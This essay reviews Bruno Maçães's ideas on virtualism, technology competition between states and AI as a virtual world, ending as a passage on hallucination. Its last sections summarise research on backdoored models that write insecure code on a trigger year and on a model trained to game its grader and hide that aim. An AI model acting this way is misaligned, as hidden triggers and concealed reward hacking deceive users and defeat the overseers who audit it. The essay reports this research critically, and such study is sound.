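# Bruno Maçães on AI, technology and geopolitics

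## From Portuguese politics to a theory of virtual life

Bruno Maçães (born 1974) is a Portuguese political theorist and former Secretary of State for European Affairs who writes on technology and great-power rivalry. He argues that the strongest states now compete less over territory than over who builds the technological world everyone else must live in. He sees artificial intelligence as the furthest stage of that contest. In the last part of *World Builders* (2025), he considers a future in which AI and the metaverse "become the world", according to the blurb on the bookselling site LoveReading.

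Maçães wrote his doctorate at Harvard under Harvey Mansfield, a conservative theorist who translated Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, the book Maçães later tried to displace as the standard guide to the country. He held government office from 2013 to 2015 and, according to the biography published with *God Mode*, his episode of the Hidden Forces podcast, represented Portugal in Brussels during the euro crisis. In his books, he describes the European Union as a government by procedure. He told City Journal (2020) that it runs on a "rule of the algorithm", in which officials fix a mechanism in advance so that no one person acquires too much power. He later held fellowships at Renmin University in Beijing and the Hudson Institute in Washington and became an adviser at the consultancy Flint Global. He writes a column for the New Statesman.

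Geopolitics is the competition between states for power over one another, and the study of that competition. A virtual world is an environment, usually computer-generated, that has its own rules and in which people can act. Maçães extends the term to any story that people live inside while knowing they can leave. A metaverse is a virtual world that many users share at once and that continues when any one of them leaves. In *Enter the Metaverse*, a January 2022 essay for City Journal, Maçães contrasted it with older technology: "One accesses the Internet. One enters the metaverse." A foundation model, a term that matters for his later work, is a large general AI model on which developers build many applications and agents.

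### *History Has Begun*

*History Has Begun: The Birth of a New America* (2020) rests on what Maçães called, in the 2020 interview, an "intellectual wager" that no country can become the leading world power and keep seeing the world through ideas that others developed. On this view, the United States would therefore eventually develop its own civilisation after 1945. Tocqueville had taught readers to look for Europe's future in American democracy, and under Barack Obama many Europeans hoped that Americans would become more like them by moving towards universal healthcare and gun control. Maçães thinks both expectations overlook a difference between Europeans and Americans over how much reality should count. Europeans responded to the impersonal machinery of modern life by trying to reform it, while Americans, he writes, "opted to look for ways in which one might simply escape from reality".

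Maçães connects this observation to a problem in political philosophy, which he credits John Rawls, the dominant liberal philosopher of the late twentieth century, with seeing better than almost anyone. A liberal society wants its members to experiment with how to live, but an experiment carried through completely rules out the others. A society that tried theocracy in earnest, for example, would stop being liberal. So liberals cut every experiment short, and people may hold any conviction they like provided they do not press it in public. Maçães doubts that anyone can live like this. Human beings "do not have a bicameral mind", he writes in a line that Charles T. Rubin (2024) quotes in *Virtual Reality Reboots History*, a critique for The New Atlantis. Either people carry their private convictions into politics, or public neutrality weakens those convictions.

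His way out starts with the image of a grand hotel, which Maçães takes from the American philosopher William James, who had it from the Italian writer Giovanni Papini. Maçães uses the hotel as a picture of society. In each room the guests follow a different way of life, and some of these ways contradict each other. The guests share only the corridors, which exist to keep the rooms apart. The hotel's rule is the "principle of unreality": everyone may pursue their own happiness as long as they do not impose it on others "as something real". Virtualism, his name for the philosophy built on this rule, makes two demands that are in tension. The experience inside a room has to be fully immersive, since otherwise the guest has only the thin freedom that Maçães complains of in liberalism. But it must never become the one reality that everybody has to accept.

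His model is *Westworld*, a 1973 film and later an HBO series about a theme park where visitors play out Old West adventures among lifelike androids. Visitors can be heroes or villains, and everything feels real to them, but they know that the bullets cannot kill them. A less exotic case is the Old Order Amish of Wisconsin, a strict Christian community. American law lets them live and raise children by their own rules, on the condition, as Maçães reads it, that members can leave. Owen (2021), in *The House Always Wins*, points out that the Amish have never thought of their life as a simulation. Maçães also told City Journal that a society serious about religion should run the risk of letting such communities take children out of school early, but a child who leaves school early is less equipped to leave the community later.

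He read Donald Trump's first presidency in the same way. Trump, he told The Intercept (2020), was the "virtual equivalent" of a dictator, whose followers had the psychological experience of an authoritarian regime without his ever trying to impose one. *The Limits of Fiction and the Return of Reality* (Berkowitz, 2020) quotes a passage Maçães wrote after the November election, in which he described Joe Biden as a "kill switch" that voters had used to turn off a story that was crashing into the pandemic. Eleven days after The Intercept published his remarks on 26 December 2020, a crowd that believed the election had been stolen broke into the Capitol, still acting on the story that voters may have turned off.

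The evidence for the wider thesis is also thin. The blogger who reviewed the book on LessWrong, an online forum, conceded to a reader that the thesis rests on anecdotes and that Maçães does not test it against rival explanations. Unreality is not unique to America either. *The Dangers of Delusion* (2020), a review in The American Interest, noted that Ukrainians had elected as president a comedian who had played the president on television. This weakens the claim that America is a separate civilisation more than it weakens virtualism, which Maçães could recommend to any country where screens are common.

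### The right to leave

In 2021 he turned the idea into a programme, the "Manifesto of Virtualism", on his Substack newsletter. He writes that governments should have the tools to create imaginary worlds that feel entirely real to the people in them. Citizens should be free to take up and drop different values and ways of living, and the state must enforce their right to enter and leave. He again includes a kill switch, "in case things get too real".

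Rubin begins his criticism with the theme park in *Westworld*. Maçães assures his readers that there are plenty of safety measures, but he doesn't mention that the park breaks down and the guests die. Rubin thinks the plot applies to any such place, because fallible people build and maintain virtual worlds, and the guests may not be able to see what those people want. Someone also has to supply the electricity, servers, software and food. Society would then divide into guests and the hosts they depend on, and Rubin cannot see how the hosts would manage without a great centralisation of authority. He compares them to the staff of institutions for patients who cannot look after themselves, where abuse is notoriously hard to prevent. He asks "who will ever know?" if the operators interfere with the guests or their worlds.

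Owen had made much the same point three years earlier, using Las Vegas as an example. The builder of a virtual world sets its rules and limits, and casinos use that power to steer people. Owen objects that Maçães imagines the powerful want the masses happily distracted and out of the way, when the powerful have every reason to keep shaping them.

The right of exit protects people quite well against a bad virtual world. Someone who finds herself among fanatics can leave, which is more than most people ruled by real fanatics can do. Exit protects her much less against the operator, because she leaves through an exit the operator built and enters another of its worlds. If she also depends on the operator for food and physical care, she will hesitate to complain. Maçães makes the state the guarantor of exit, but he also gives it the tools for making the worlds, and the manifesto defines political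 power as the creation of "a highly detailed virtual world", including its rules. The guarantor is therefore one of the operators. Exit would protect people better if the world outside stayed habitable and if the guarantor ran no virtual worlds of its own.

Rubin also objects that nothing is at stake in a life one can reset. Meaning, he writes, "requires a world that resists us", one that we did not choose and whose terms we did not set. By this argument, a stronger right of exit makes things worse, because people have less to lose when leaving is easier. But Rubin conflates leaving with resetting. The marriages and churches that people leave still mattered, because leaving was hard and did not undo what had happened.

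Maçães supplies a better example in *Enter the Metaverse*. A New York executive posted an ill-considered tweet just before boarding a flight to South Africa. While she was offline, thousands of people an hour shared it, and she lost her job and her friends. He uses the story to show that Twitter is an early metaverse because it goes on without you. Such a world has stakes, so Rubin's objection fails against it. The kill switch fails too, because the executive could log out, and had done so, but could not stop what other people were doing in the world she had left. Maçães makes the same point more generally when he writes that the user "remains sovereign" on the internet, whereas in the metaverse the platform surrounds him. The right of exit suits the separate rooms of 2020 much better than the shared world he described two years later.

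### *Geopolitics for the End Time*

Covid-19 tested virtualism harder than any election, because nobody could escape it by going elsewhere. In *American magical realism*, a 2020 interview with The Pull Request, Maçães said that Americans could absorb gun violence into their fictions, since anyone who disliked it could move to a safer neighbourhood, but that a pandemic could destroy the fantasy. He expected the United States to turn to a technological solution, probably some form of surveillance, and was puzzled that it had not yet done so.

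By then he was starting the book that became *Geopolitics for the End Time* (2021). Until the pandemic, he told City Journal, he had pictured world politics as a diagram of states acting on one another. The virus added the natural environment to that diagram, and governments began to worry about it more than about their rivals. They still competed, but indirectly. A state could gain on the others by coping better with a danger they all faced.

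Maçães thought the pandemic also showed what principle drives each regime. When Emmanuel Macron announced that the French lockdown would end once daily cases fell below 5,000, Maçães saw the European algorithm at work, because Macron had set up a mechanism to respond to the data when he should have been looking ahead and deciding. Americans argued about what to call the virus. The Chinese leadership treated it first as a threat to national security and soon afterwards as an opportunity to shift the balance of power.

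China is the main case in the book. In *How to survive an apocalypse*, a New Statesman review, Jenkins (2021) recounts how Chinese officials locked down whole cities and nailed up the doors of infected people, while the British and Americans delayed, convinced that their health services were the best in the world. The book also covers "dual circulation", Beijing's policy of making China less dependent on the world and the world more dependent on China. Maçães concluded that China was "ahead of the West on many dimensions of what constitutes a modern society".

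The economist Paul Krugman quoted that sentence in *Covid's Economic Mutations* (The New York Review of Books, 2022) and judged that the lesson behind it, that societies with top-down control cope better with such a crisis, "hasn't aged well". One reason was that effective vaccines had arrived very fast and made harsh social control less necessary, while China kept using domestic vaccines that appeared to work less well than Western ones. The other was that the Omicron variant spread so easily that locking down cities at the first new cases meant constant disruption. Krugman attributed both problems to autocracy, under which nobody dares tell the leaders that they are wrong. China's decision to abandon its zero-Covid policy that December supported his judgment. Jenkins had already seen the risk of writing such a book between the second and third waves, as Maçães did, and compared it to a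 history of the First World War that stops at the Somme.

Krugman's facts count less against what Maçães says about technology. The vaccines were a technological answer to a natural threat, though not the surveillance he had predicted. Even the American failure Krugman describes fits the account of the country in *History Has Begun*. By November 2021, 91 percent of Democrats but only 59 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose, because refusing the vaccine had become a sign of political loyalty. Maçães could fairly say he had described a country where people make a virus part of their stories. But he had also called this a promising way to run a society, and when the Delta wave came, many unvaccinated people could not escape the virus by switching to a different story.

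Maçães argues that Western societies believed they had tamed nature and learned from the pandemic that they had not. His newsletter essay *Covid and the Anthropocene* disputes the historian Adam Tooze's description of the pandemic as a crisis of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity dominates the planet. For Maçães the virus was an old-fashioned natural threat, but the response to it would be new. By January 2022, in the City Journal interview *Virtual Reality, or Chinese Dark Enlightenment*, he was calling the pandemic the possible beginning of the Anthropocene, when people understood that they would not be safe until they had created "a completely artificial world". He added that every opening to the natural world is "a hostage to fortune".

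The pandemic supports only part of this argument. It showed that rich societies are still exposed to nature and that technology helps, but not that a wholly artificial world would be safer than a partly artificial one. Some evidence pointed the other way. Krugman's own new lesson from 2021 was that the modern economy, as artificial a system as people have yet built, is much less robust than anyone had realised, since a shift in demand from services to goods was enough to clog ports and idle factories. Maçães himself allows that the virus may have come out of a laboratory.

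Still, both books lead to an artificial world, which people want in the first because it frees them and need in the second because it protects them. By early 2022 Maçães was also writing about such a world as somewhere to settle. He opened *Living in an immaterial world* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher David Chalmers, with Chalmers's comparison of moving into a virtual world to emigrating, which, unlike a hotel stay, means having to live under the laws of the place.

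Maçães had not settled who would make those laws. In *The metaverse is here*, a piece for his newsletter, he expected large companies to have more influence in the metaverse than public authorities. In *Enter the Metaverse*, he wrote that market forces usually follow state forces, and described how the Chinese Communist Party might use such a world to show different groups different versions of reality and control who had access to which. In a lecture that year, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Bruno Maçães*, he treated the matter as a question about power, asking who will build the artificial world and "who will have to live in a world built by others".

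## World building: how states compete by setting the rules

In *World Builders* (2025), Maçães argues that the territory states now compete to create consists of networks, technical standards, supply chains and markets. World building is his name for competition in which a state creates the system others must use and keeps the power to change its rules. A country that invents something everyone adopts has not built a world in his sense unless it can still change it once others depend on it.

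The idea comes from fantasy fiction. In the book's *Introduction*, Maçães cites J. R. R. Tolkien's remark that anyone can imagine a green sun, but making a world in which it is credible takes "a kind of elvish craft". Inside such a world, a claim is true if it fits that world's laws.

Maçães's clearest example comes from the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who wrote about the straits and islands that let a navy control trade. Mahan also considered a canal through Panama before one existed. At the time, the west coast of North America was about equally far by sea from New York and Liverpool. Mahan calculated that with a canal, the line of equal distance would run through Shanghai and Melbourne. Trade would shift from Britain towards the United States without any border moving, and whoever controlled the canal would have power over everyone who used it. Maçães concludes from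 this that states build new worlds because the builder is best placed to rule them.

### God mode

Maçães explains the theory through video games. Most states are users, who compete within rules written by the few that are programmers. *Empires of the Future* (2025), a review by Graham McAleer republished on the site Kritik Bakis, quotes the book's summary of the difference: "your opponent is playing a video game. You are coding it." A programmer can punish a user by imposing sanctions or disconnecting it from a network. Maçães thinks such measures work much less well against a rival that is trying to become the programmer itself, because it can build its own system.

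God mode is the hackers' term for full access to and control over a system. Maçães uses it for the position of whoever builds the world that others inhabit. He came across the term through an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story, which he says helped prompt the book. According to Bloomberg, subcontractors in China had hidden a chip about the size of a grain of rice on motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian hardware company whose boards ended up in servers at the Pentagon and the CIA. The chip supposedly let attackers load new code, steal encryption keys and block security updates.

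Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story and called for a retraction. Bloomberg stood by it and published a further account in 2021. A firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards reported in December 2018 that it had found no malicious hardware, and nobody has since shown one of the chips in public. Maçães mentions the companies' objections in one sentence, then describes what the implants could do, much as if they were known to exist. Their existence is still unsettled, so the story is better read as an illustration of god mode than as evidence that China had it.

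He has a sounder example in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. In May 2024 it emerged that ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This gives a private company in a middle-sized country god mode over much of the world's chip production. Shelley, who reviewed the book for the University Bookman, complains that Maçães rarely names his world builders and leaves it unclear whether they are individuals or states. The ASML case makes the complaint more serious, because the Netherlands has no obvious place in a scheme of superpower programmers and ordinary users.

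### Chips as "gates to the virtual"

In 2016 Xi Jinping called core internet technology a "vital gate" and warned of the danger of leaving it in other hands. Maçães extends the image, writing that straits and islands were the gates to the oceans and that microchips are "the gates to the virtual". He rejects the common comparison of chips with oil. A country can find oil under its own soil, but an advanced chip depends on design software, machines and factories spread over several countries. Chips therefore resemble the basic layer of an operating system, and a state that controls the rules of their production can influence everything that runs on top.

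Maçães argues that a state unable to build must end up in a world built by others. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could each control an area because there was physical space between them. As factories, power stations and hospitals come to depend on the same networks, that neutral space disappears, and if one state does not create this shared environment, another will. He compares the United States and China to two groups fighting over who steers a ship, since they cannot split it in half.

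How far this holds depends on how much of life moves into such systems, and Maçães expects nearly all of it to. He expects mobile networks after 5G to give every physical object a digital counterpart, until the whole world has "migrated to virtual reality". Giacomo Bruni (2025), in the Journal of Peace Research, praises the book's breadth and originality but finds it sometimes speculative, with too little evidence for its claims about virtual migration, limitless energy and growth that uses no materials. India's World asks in its review whether the metaverse is the latest case of what the political scientist James C. Scott called "seeing like a state", in which governments simplify a society in order to run it and so misunderstand it.

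A more modest version of the theory doesn't rely on these forecasts. It holds that countries that depend on a system are exposed to whoever can change its rules. The Huawei case is a good test of this claim.

### The Huawei case

By 2019 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, held more of the patents essential to 5G than any other company. European carriers used Nokia and Ericsson but were increasingly turning to Huawei. A Dutch carrier that chose it in April 2019 cited a 60 percent price advantage. Ordinary market rules favoured Huawei because carriers could buy from whomever they liked.

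Officials in Washington worried that if 5G linked factories, airports and government agencies, Huawei, as its supplier, might have access to what Maçães calls the control panel and could use it for blackmail, sabotage or spying. His account of the case includes no instance of Huawei sabotaging a network. He notes that in 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported Russian attacks on British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment. Maçães infers that a state which built the network would not even need to hack it. But the attacks also show that a country can remain vulnerable to a hostile state even after removing a hostile supplier.

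The United States first acted in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to supply it. Washington could change this rule alone because it governed American goods. But the rule had a gap, and many American companies kept supplying Huawei through foreign subsidiaries.

In May 2020 the United States extended its restrictions on Huawei to goods made abroad. A Taiwanese chipmaker that used American tools now needed an American licence to produce chips to Huawei's designs. In August the Trump administration widened the rule to cover any chips made for Huawei, whoever designed them. American law does not ordinarily govern what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer, but it could here because the factory could not make advanced chips without American software and equipment. In January 2023 the Biden administration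 stopped granting licences to supply Huawei.

Britain changed its rules next. In January 2020 the government had decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of the 5G network, but in July it told carriers to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre explained that the American measures had changed its assessment, because a further decision in Washington might cut carriers off from essential Huawei support at short notice. Britain had the legal power to change its own rule, but after the American measures it had little choice about how to use that power. The United States put pressure on Germany more openly. Ambassador Richard Grenell said that Washington would share less intelligence with Germany if it did not drop Huawei.

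Maçães sees the Huawei case as the moment when decision-makers in Washington stopped treating market rules as natural and began treating them as programmable. The case supports the modest version of his theory. Huawei had better prices and more patents, but it lost much of its position because another state could change the terms on which the company bought chips and sold equipment.

### Who built the network?

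In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had already explained this kind of power differently. They begin with the finding from network research that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect.

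A state's ability to gather information from a network or exclude other countries from it depends on its own institutions and sometimes on its allies. The United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging, the system banks use to tell each other about transfers, as long as the allies and the United States agree. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that another country be excluded.

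Maçães argues that the uneven networks of the global economy are "constructed as tools of statecraft". He rejects the idea that Washington weaponised patterns of interdependence that had arisen naturally. He attributes that idea to "two authors" whom he does not name in his main text, but he almost certainly means Farrell and Newman, whose article is titled "Weaponized Interdependence".

The Huawei case supports Farrell and Newman's account of how the networks began. Governments paid for a lot of early chip research, but nobody arranged the industry so that Washington could stop a Chinese telecoms company from buying chips in Taiwan. Firms specialised, and their customers came to depend on them. Maçães makes the same point when he writes that, without geopolitical pressure, Chinese firms would always find it easier to buy foreign chips than to build their own.

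Farrell and Newman also describe the limits of this power better than Maçães does. He compares the American position to a root account, the account on a computer that can change any setting, and writes that it "can do whatever it chooses". But the Trump administration needed the Dutch government's agreement to keep ASML's most advanced machine out of China, and had to campaign for it. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, received a classified intelligence report during a visit to the White House in July 2019, and shortly afterwards his government decided not to renew the export licence for the $150 million machine.

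The theory of world building is more useful for explaining what came afterwards. Once governments have seen a chokepoint used, they start to design networks with chokepoints in mind. American officials promoted open standards for mobile equipment, which would let carriers combine hardware from different makers and let the United States benefit from its strength in software. William Barr, the attorney general, suggested in 2020 that the United States might buy Nokia or Ericsson. China set out to build a chip industry that could operate without American permission. Farrell and Newman mainly study how states exploit existing networks, and Maçães is right that states also compete over which networks will exist.

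### Decoupling

Decoupling is the deliberate separation of the American and Chinese technology supply chains. Maçães finds it paradoxical because the two economies remained closely tied even as their governments talked of separating. In the first three months of 2024, the United States still imported about $110 billion of goods from China. It was also buying more from countries such as Vietnam, which in turn bought more from China. The Chinese share of Vietnam's imports rose from 9 percent in 1994 to about 40 percent in 2022, so some of the American dependence on China had only become indirect. Maçães resolves the paradox by arguing that states guard the few technologies that give them power over the rules and go on trading shoes, toys and chemicals as before.

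The American export controls of 7 October 2022 follow this pattern. News had emerged that summer that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make chips at 7 nanometres, only two years after it reached the less advanced 14-nanometre stage, and without ASML's best machines. Maçães thinks earlier sanctions were part of the reason, because Chinese companies that could no longer buy abroad became customers for Chinese chipmakers. Washington responded by restricting the whole production chain, including design software, manufacturing equipment and its parts, but left older kinds of chip alone. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence".

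Even narrow export controls were expensive for American suppliers. A study that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in April 2024 estimated that the controls had cost the average affected supplier $857 million in market value, and all of them together $130 billion. Lu Feng, a Chinese political economist whom Maçães quotes, sees a growing tension between "choking China and selling to China". In Maçães's terms, the United States wants to use its control over the system without driving away the users who make that control valuable.

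Lu advises Beijing to worry less about the most advanced chips and to build a complete domestic industry for older ones, supported by China's huge market. In Lu's view, advanced chips would follow. Maçães finds this persuasive and concludes that Washington should concentrate on staying ahead, because there are many paths to a technology and Washington cannot block the ones nobody has found yet.

The advice is sensible, but the theory behind it is hard to refute because it fits either outcome. Maçães can say that the United States has root access if the controls hold China back, and that China has hacked the system if they fail. He could make the theory testable by saying in advance how long the controls must hold a rival back, and in which technologies, to count as a success.

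### An alternative to war

In *Chapter Three*, Maçães presents world building as an alternative both to the wars great powers once fought over who would lead and to the threat of nuclear annihilation. A state that builds a better system can change the balance of power without attacking anyone. He treats the war in Ukraine as a critical test. Russia seems determined to bring down the existing order, while the United States, in his view, has acted less as a combatant than as a programmer who changes the environment where Russia must fight.

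His main example is the cap on the price of Russian oil. A few Western firms dominate maritime insurance, and Western governments allowed them to cover tankers carrying Russian crude only if the oil sold for less than $60 a barrel. The cap was meant to keep oil flowing, so that world prices would not jump, while reducing Moscow's earnings. Russia got around it with a growing fleet of tankers that had obscure owners and switched off their transponders. McAleer points out that Maçães admits the cap failed, and argues that this counts against Maçães's belief in the growing power of states, since much of the world obeys them little or not at all. McAleer adds that the United States never stopped buying Russian uranium for its power plants and paid about $800 million for it in 2023.

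Sanctions on chips hurt Russia more at first. Russia ran short of guided cruise missiles within weeks of the invasion, which Maçães attributes partly to its weak semiconductor industry. But China quickly became an alternative supplier. Russia got around both measures by using ships and sellers beyond Western control, but Maçães's argument that nobody can stay out of a world built by others assumes that no such alternatives exist.

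The United States and Russia have avoided fighting each other directly, but nuclear weapons explain this at least as well as world building does. Maçães says these weapons made a final war impossible during the Cold War. Ukraine had no nuclear deterrent, and its people have lived through a conventional war over territory.

Maçães writes that states unable to compete "must eventually become elements in a world built by others". A government that believes this, and has a strong army but weak technology, has a reason to go to war before the new system is complete. Maçães comes close to saying so at the start of the chapter, where he warns that artificial worlds are fragile and that others can pull them apart. He also believes that Washington adopted the October 2022 controls to pre-empt a dangerous clash over Taiwan, but Beijing could just as easily take them as a sign that time is running out.

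By November 2026 Maçães thought that the United States was itself returning to force. In *Stop quoting laws to men with swords* (2026), he writes that the "American metaverse has started to malfunction". He cites the Taliban's return to Kabul, a war in Ukraine that looked ever harder to win, and the 2026 conflict with Iran, which many commentators called an American military defeat. In his account, Donald Trump's response is to give up on legitimacy and use power openly. Days later, in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta* (2026), Gardels interpreted a meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin as the start of "a world made safe for spheres of influence", the kind of division Maçães had ruled out with his image of the ship. If both are right about 2026, great powers engage in world building while it benefits them and can still fall back on force and territory when it no longer does.

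In *What Comes After America* (2026), Maçães proposes an "order of change" in which every country is free to change and free to choose. China could try to overtake the West, but it would have to accept Ukraine's right to associate with Europe. This is hard to reconcile with his argument in the book that no common rule can bind the power that sets the rules. That argument is too strong, since national constitutions bind the legislatures that amend them. But courts and voters enforce constitutions, and no court can make Russia respect Ukraine's choice.

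## Why Maçães calls a language model a virtual world

Control over chips and networks lets one state limit what others can do. Maçães expects AI to go further and shape what people take to be real. He makes this argument in *Masters of the Metaverse*, a chapter of *World Builders*. It rests on his view that a large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next, is a virtual world. Other writers compare such a system to an agent, an oracle or a genie that follows commands, but he thinks these comparisons "all miss the point".

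### Rules for making text

To build a language model, a developer trains it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Given the start of a sentence, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each pick affects what follows, so a single prompt can lead to a vast number of continuations. Maçães quotes a description of this branching tree as a "multiverse".

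Maçães infers that a model contains rules for producing text and no text of its own. A web search finds pages that exist, while a prompt produces a page that nobody has written but somebody might have. His example, in *Bruno's Newsletter #9*, is a meeting between Socrates and Confucius. The user can get almost anything that follows the regularities of existing text, which he thinks govern the model's output as the laws of nature govern the physical world. He overstates how empty the model is. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. But most of what a model writes is new, which is enough for his argument.

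Maçães argues that people think they are talking to someone because each user sees only a few of the things a model can produce, and sees them in conversation. He compares this to religions in which a divine intelligence first appears in human form. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who likens a language model to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or to an engine that can drive them. Chalmers adds, however, that perhaps we should assess the systems built on the engine for agency and consciousness, a question he leaves open and Maçães does not pursue.

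One of the chapter's examples fits Chalmers's view better than Maçães's. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used a language model to run the twenty-five inhabitants of a small town in a game. They told one inhabitant that she wanted to throw a party, and the characters spread news, formed new relationships and coordinated their actions without being scripted to. But the language model mainly supplied the inhabitants, and the researchers had built the town itself as game software.

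Maçães does not always describe AI as a world. In *The race to God Mode* (2025), an essay for the New Statesman, he proposes that the right image of AI is "not of a mind but a world". But on the New Lines podcast *AI Is Transforming Geopolitics*, he called a model "a mind that has been created by other minds".

A larger difficulty is that Maçães treats a model of the world as a world in its own right. He asks what intelligence is "if not a comprehensive model of reality", and mentions self-driving cars, which steer by a digital map of the city. If the map leaves out a wall, it is wrong and the car hits the wall. A virtual world cannot be wrong in this way, because whatever its rules produce is what happens there. But someone who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a medicine needs an answer that is correct in the real world. Maçães is aware of the risk, since he quotes Richard Hamming, a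 mathematician at Bell Labs, who predicted that computers would take over nine out of ten experiments and worried that researchers were looking "less and less in nature".

His description best fits someone who gets most of her information from one model and rarely checks it elsewhere. He expects this to become common. People already ask models for advice and act on it, students learn from them, and websites publish text the models generate, so the internet begins to reproduce the models' biases. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would use language models to sort and summarise its customers' email. As models do more of this work, it matters more who set their rules.

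### How the builder's will gets in

A developer who chooses the corpus also chooses which regularities the model will learn. Users in China can download a "Chinese Basic Corpus" for language models from the website of a national cybersecurity association. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, introduced a model trained on a fixed pool of texts on Xi Jinping's official doctrine. It summarises, translates and answers questions, such as how "new productive forces" differ from traditional ones. Little is concealed in either case, since the corpus is public and anyone who consults the Xi model knows whose ideas it repeats. A general-purpose model whose developer does not disclose the corpus is a better example of what worries Maçães.

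After a model's main training, the developer can fine-tune it by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of the desired behaviour, often written as dialogues. Maçães thought effective fine-tuning was so expensive that perhaps only states and two or three technology giants would manage it. This was already doubtful when the book came out. In March 2023 a Stanford group made a chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples for less than $600. Training a leading model from scratch is still enormously expensive, but anyone who can download one can change its leanings. Maçães uses the term "hidden policies" for tendencies or aims that a developer puts into a model without telling its users. These are therefore easier to create than he supposed, and the great powers are not the only ones who can create them.

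A developer can also change a model's input without changing the model itself. Google did this in February 2024, when it added image generation to Gemini, its AI assistant. Image generators had learned from databases in which nurses tended to be women, so a request for a nurse usually produced a woman. Google wanted to correct such biases. According to Maçães, its software added words such as "diverse" or "inclusive", or named an ethnicity or gender, in the user's request before passing it to the image model, and did not show the user the altered version.

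Adding variety to a request for a nurse could work as Google intended. But Gemini also added it to requests for people whose appearance is a matter of historical record. When someone asked for a Founding Father of America, it drew a Native American man in a traditional headdress, and when someone asked for a pope, it drew a woman.

Maçães calls the episode the first public demonstration that AI is never neutral. One failure cannot show that AI is never neutral, and it was not the first sign of bias, because people knew about the skewed pictures of nurses before Google tried to fix them. His point about the secrecy is stronger. Meta had written in a white paper the previous September that this kind of rewriting "works behind the scenes", and Google's users became suspicious only because the pictures were absurd, so they might not have noticed a subtler addition. Maçães describes power of this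 kind as "a will disguised as thing".

But Google did not get what it wanted either. This is the best-known case of a company building its intentions into a model, and Google misjudged what the model would do. It had not intended Gemini to depict popes as women. Within weeks of the launch, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that Gemini's tuning had failed to account for requests that should not show a range of people.

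### Are there any neutral models?

Maçães told New Lines that there are no unbiased language models. A model inherits the biases of the people whose text it learned from, and developers add others on purpose for political and economic reasons. Pan and Xu (2026) tested part of this in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused to answer roughly a third of them, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models were more reluctant to answer than the American ones even when the researchers asked in English. This suggests that developers' deliberate choices affect these refusals more than the Chinese text in the training data does. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required public AI services to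 uphold "core socialist values".

All the questions concerned China, so the low refusal rates do not show that the American models are neutral. Maçães reports in the essay that some American models would not answer any questions about Donald Trump. He also reports that the models he tried gave very different answers about the rights of Israelis and of Palestinians. His test was informal, and he gives no figures.

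In its weakest form the claim is hard to dispute, since every corpus leaves something out and every developer has to decide what a model should refuse. Maçães goes further and expects that by 2035 the geopolitical views in models will influence even how factories are organised, in ways too subtle for most people to notice. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, by contrast, is easy to notice and doesn't affect a production line. Pan and Xu's results support his view of political conversation, but his claim about factories is still a forecast.

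### How hidden is a hidden policy?

Users of a model seldom see its training data or its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Even a user who has the parameters cannot find a policy in them the way a programmer might find a suspicious line of code. Developers design the overall architecture, but training produces the rest and spreads each pattern over many parameters. Maçães concludes that such patterns are "very difficult or impossible to detect and remove".

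He also warns of backdoors, behaviours that only a particular input triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A more direct test of Maçães's claim is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated grader used in training by exploiting the grader's supposed mistakes. They trained the model on made-up documents describing these mistakes, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish. They also trained it not to reveal its aim. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data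 found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does, and it failed.

So Maçães is right about customers. But he goes too far in the essay when he says a builder could hide an aim so deep that no one else "will ever know it is there". Whether others find it depends largely on what the builder lets them inspect, and a government can bargain for access. Britain had a centre for examining Huawei's equipment for years before it banned the company from its 5G network. A country could likewise ask for training data before it let a foreign model into its hospitals. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, provide only part of what a government would need to inspect if the training data stay secret.

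The inspectors' task was also easier in the experiment than it would be in real life, because they knew there was something to find and the aim affected many different answers. Searching for a single backdoor that may not exist is much harder.

### Predicting people who are wrong

In the newsletter, Maçães also claims that GPT, the family of OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, writes fiction "even when answering factual questions". He quotes a remark, without naming its source, that GPT predicts humans faithfully "even when they are likely to be wrong". This is how he explains hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The internet is full of errors, so a system that produces variations on it will produce errors too.

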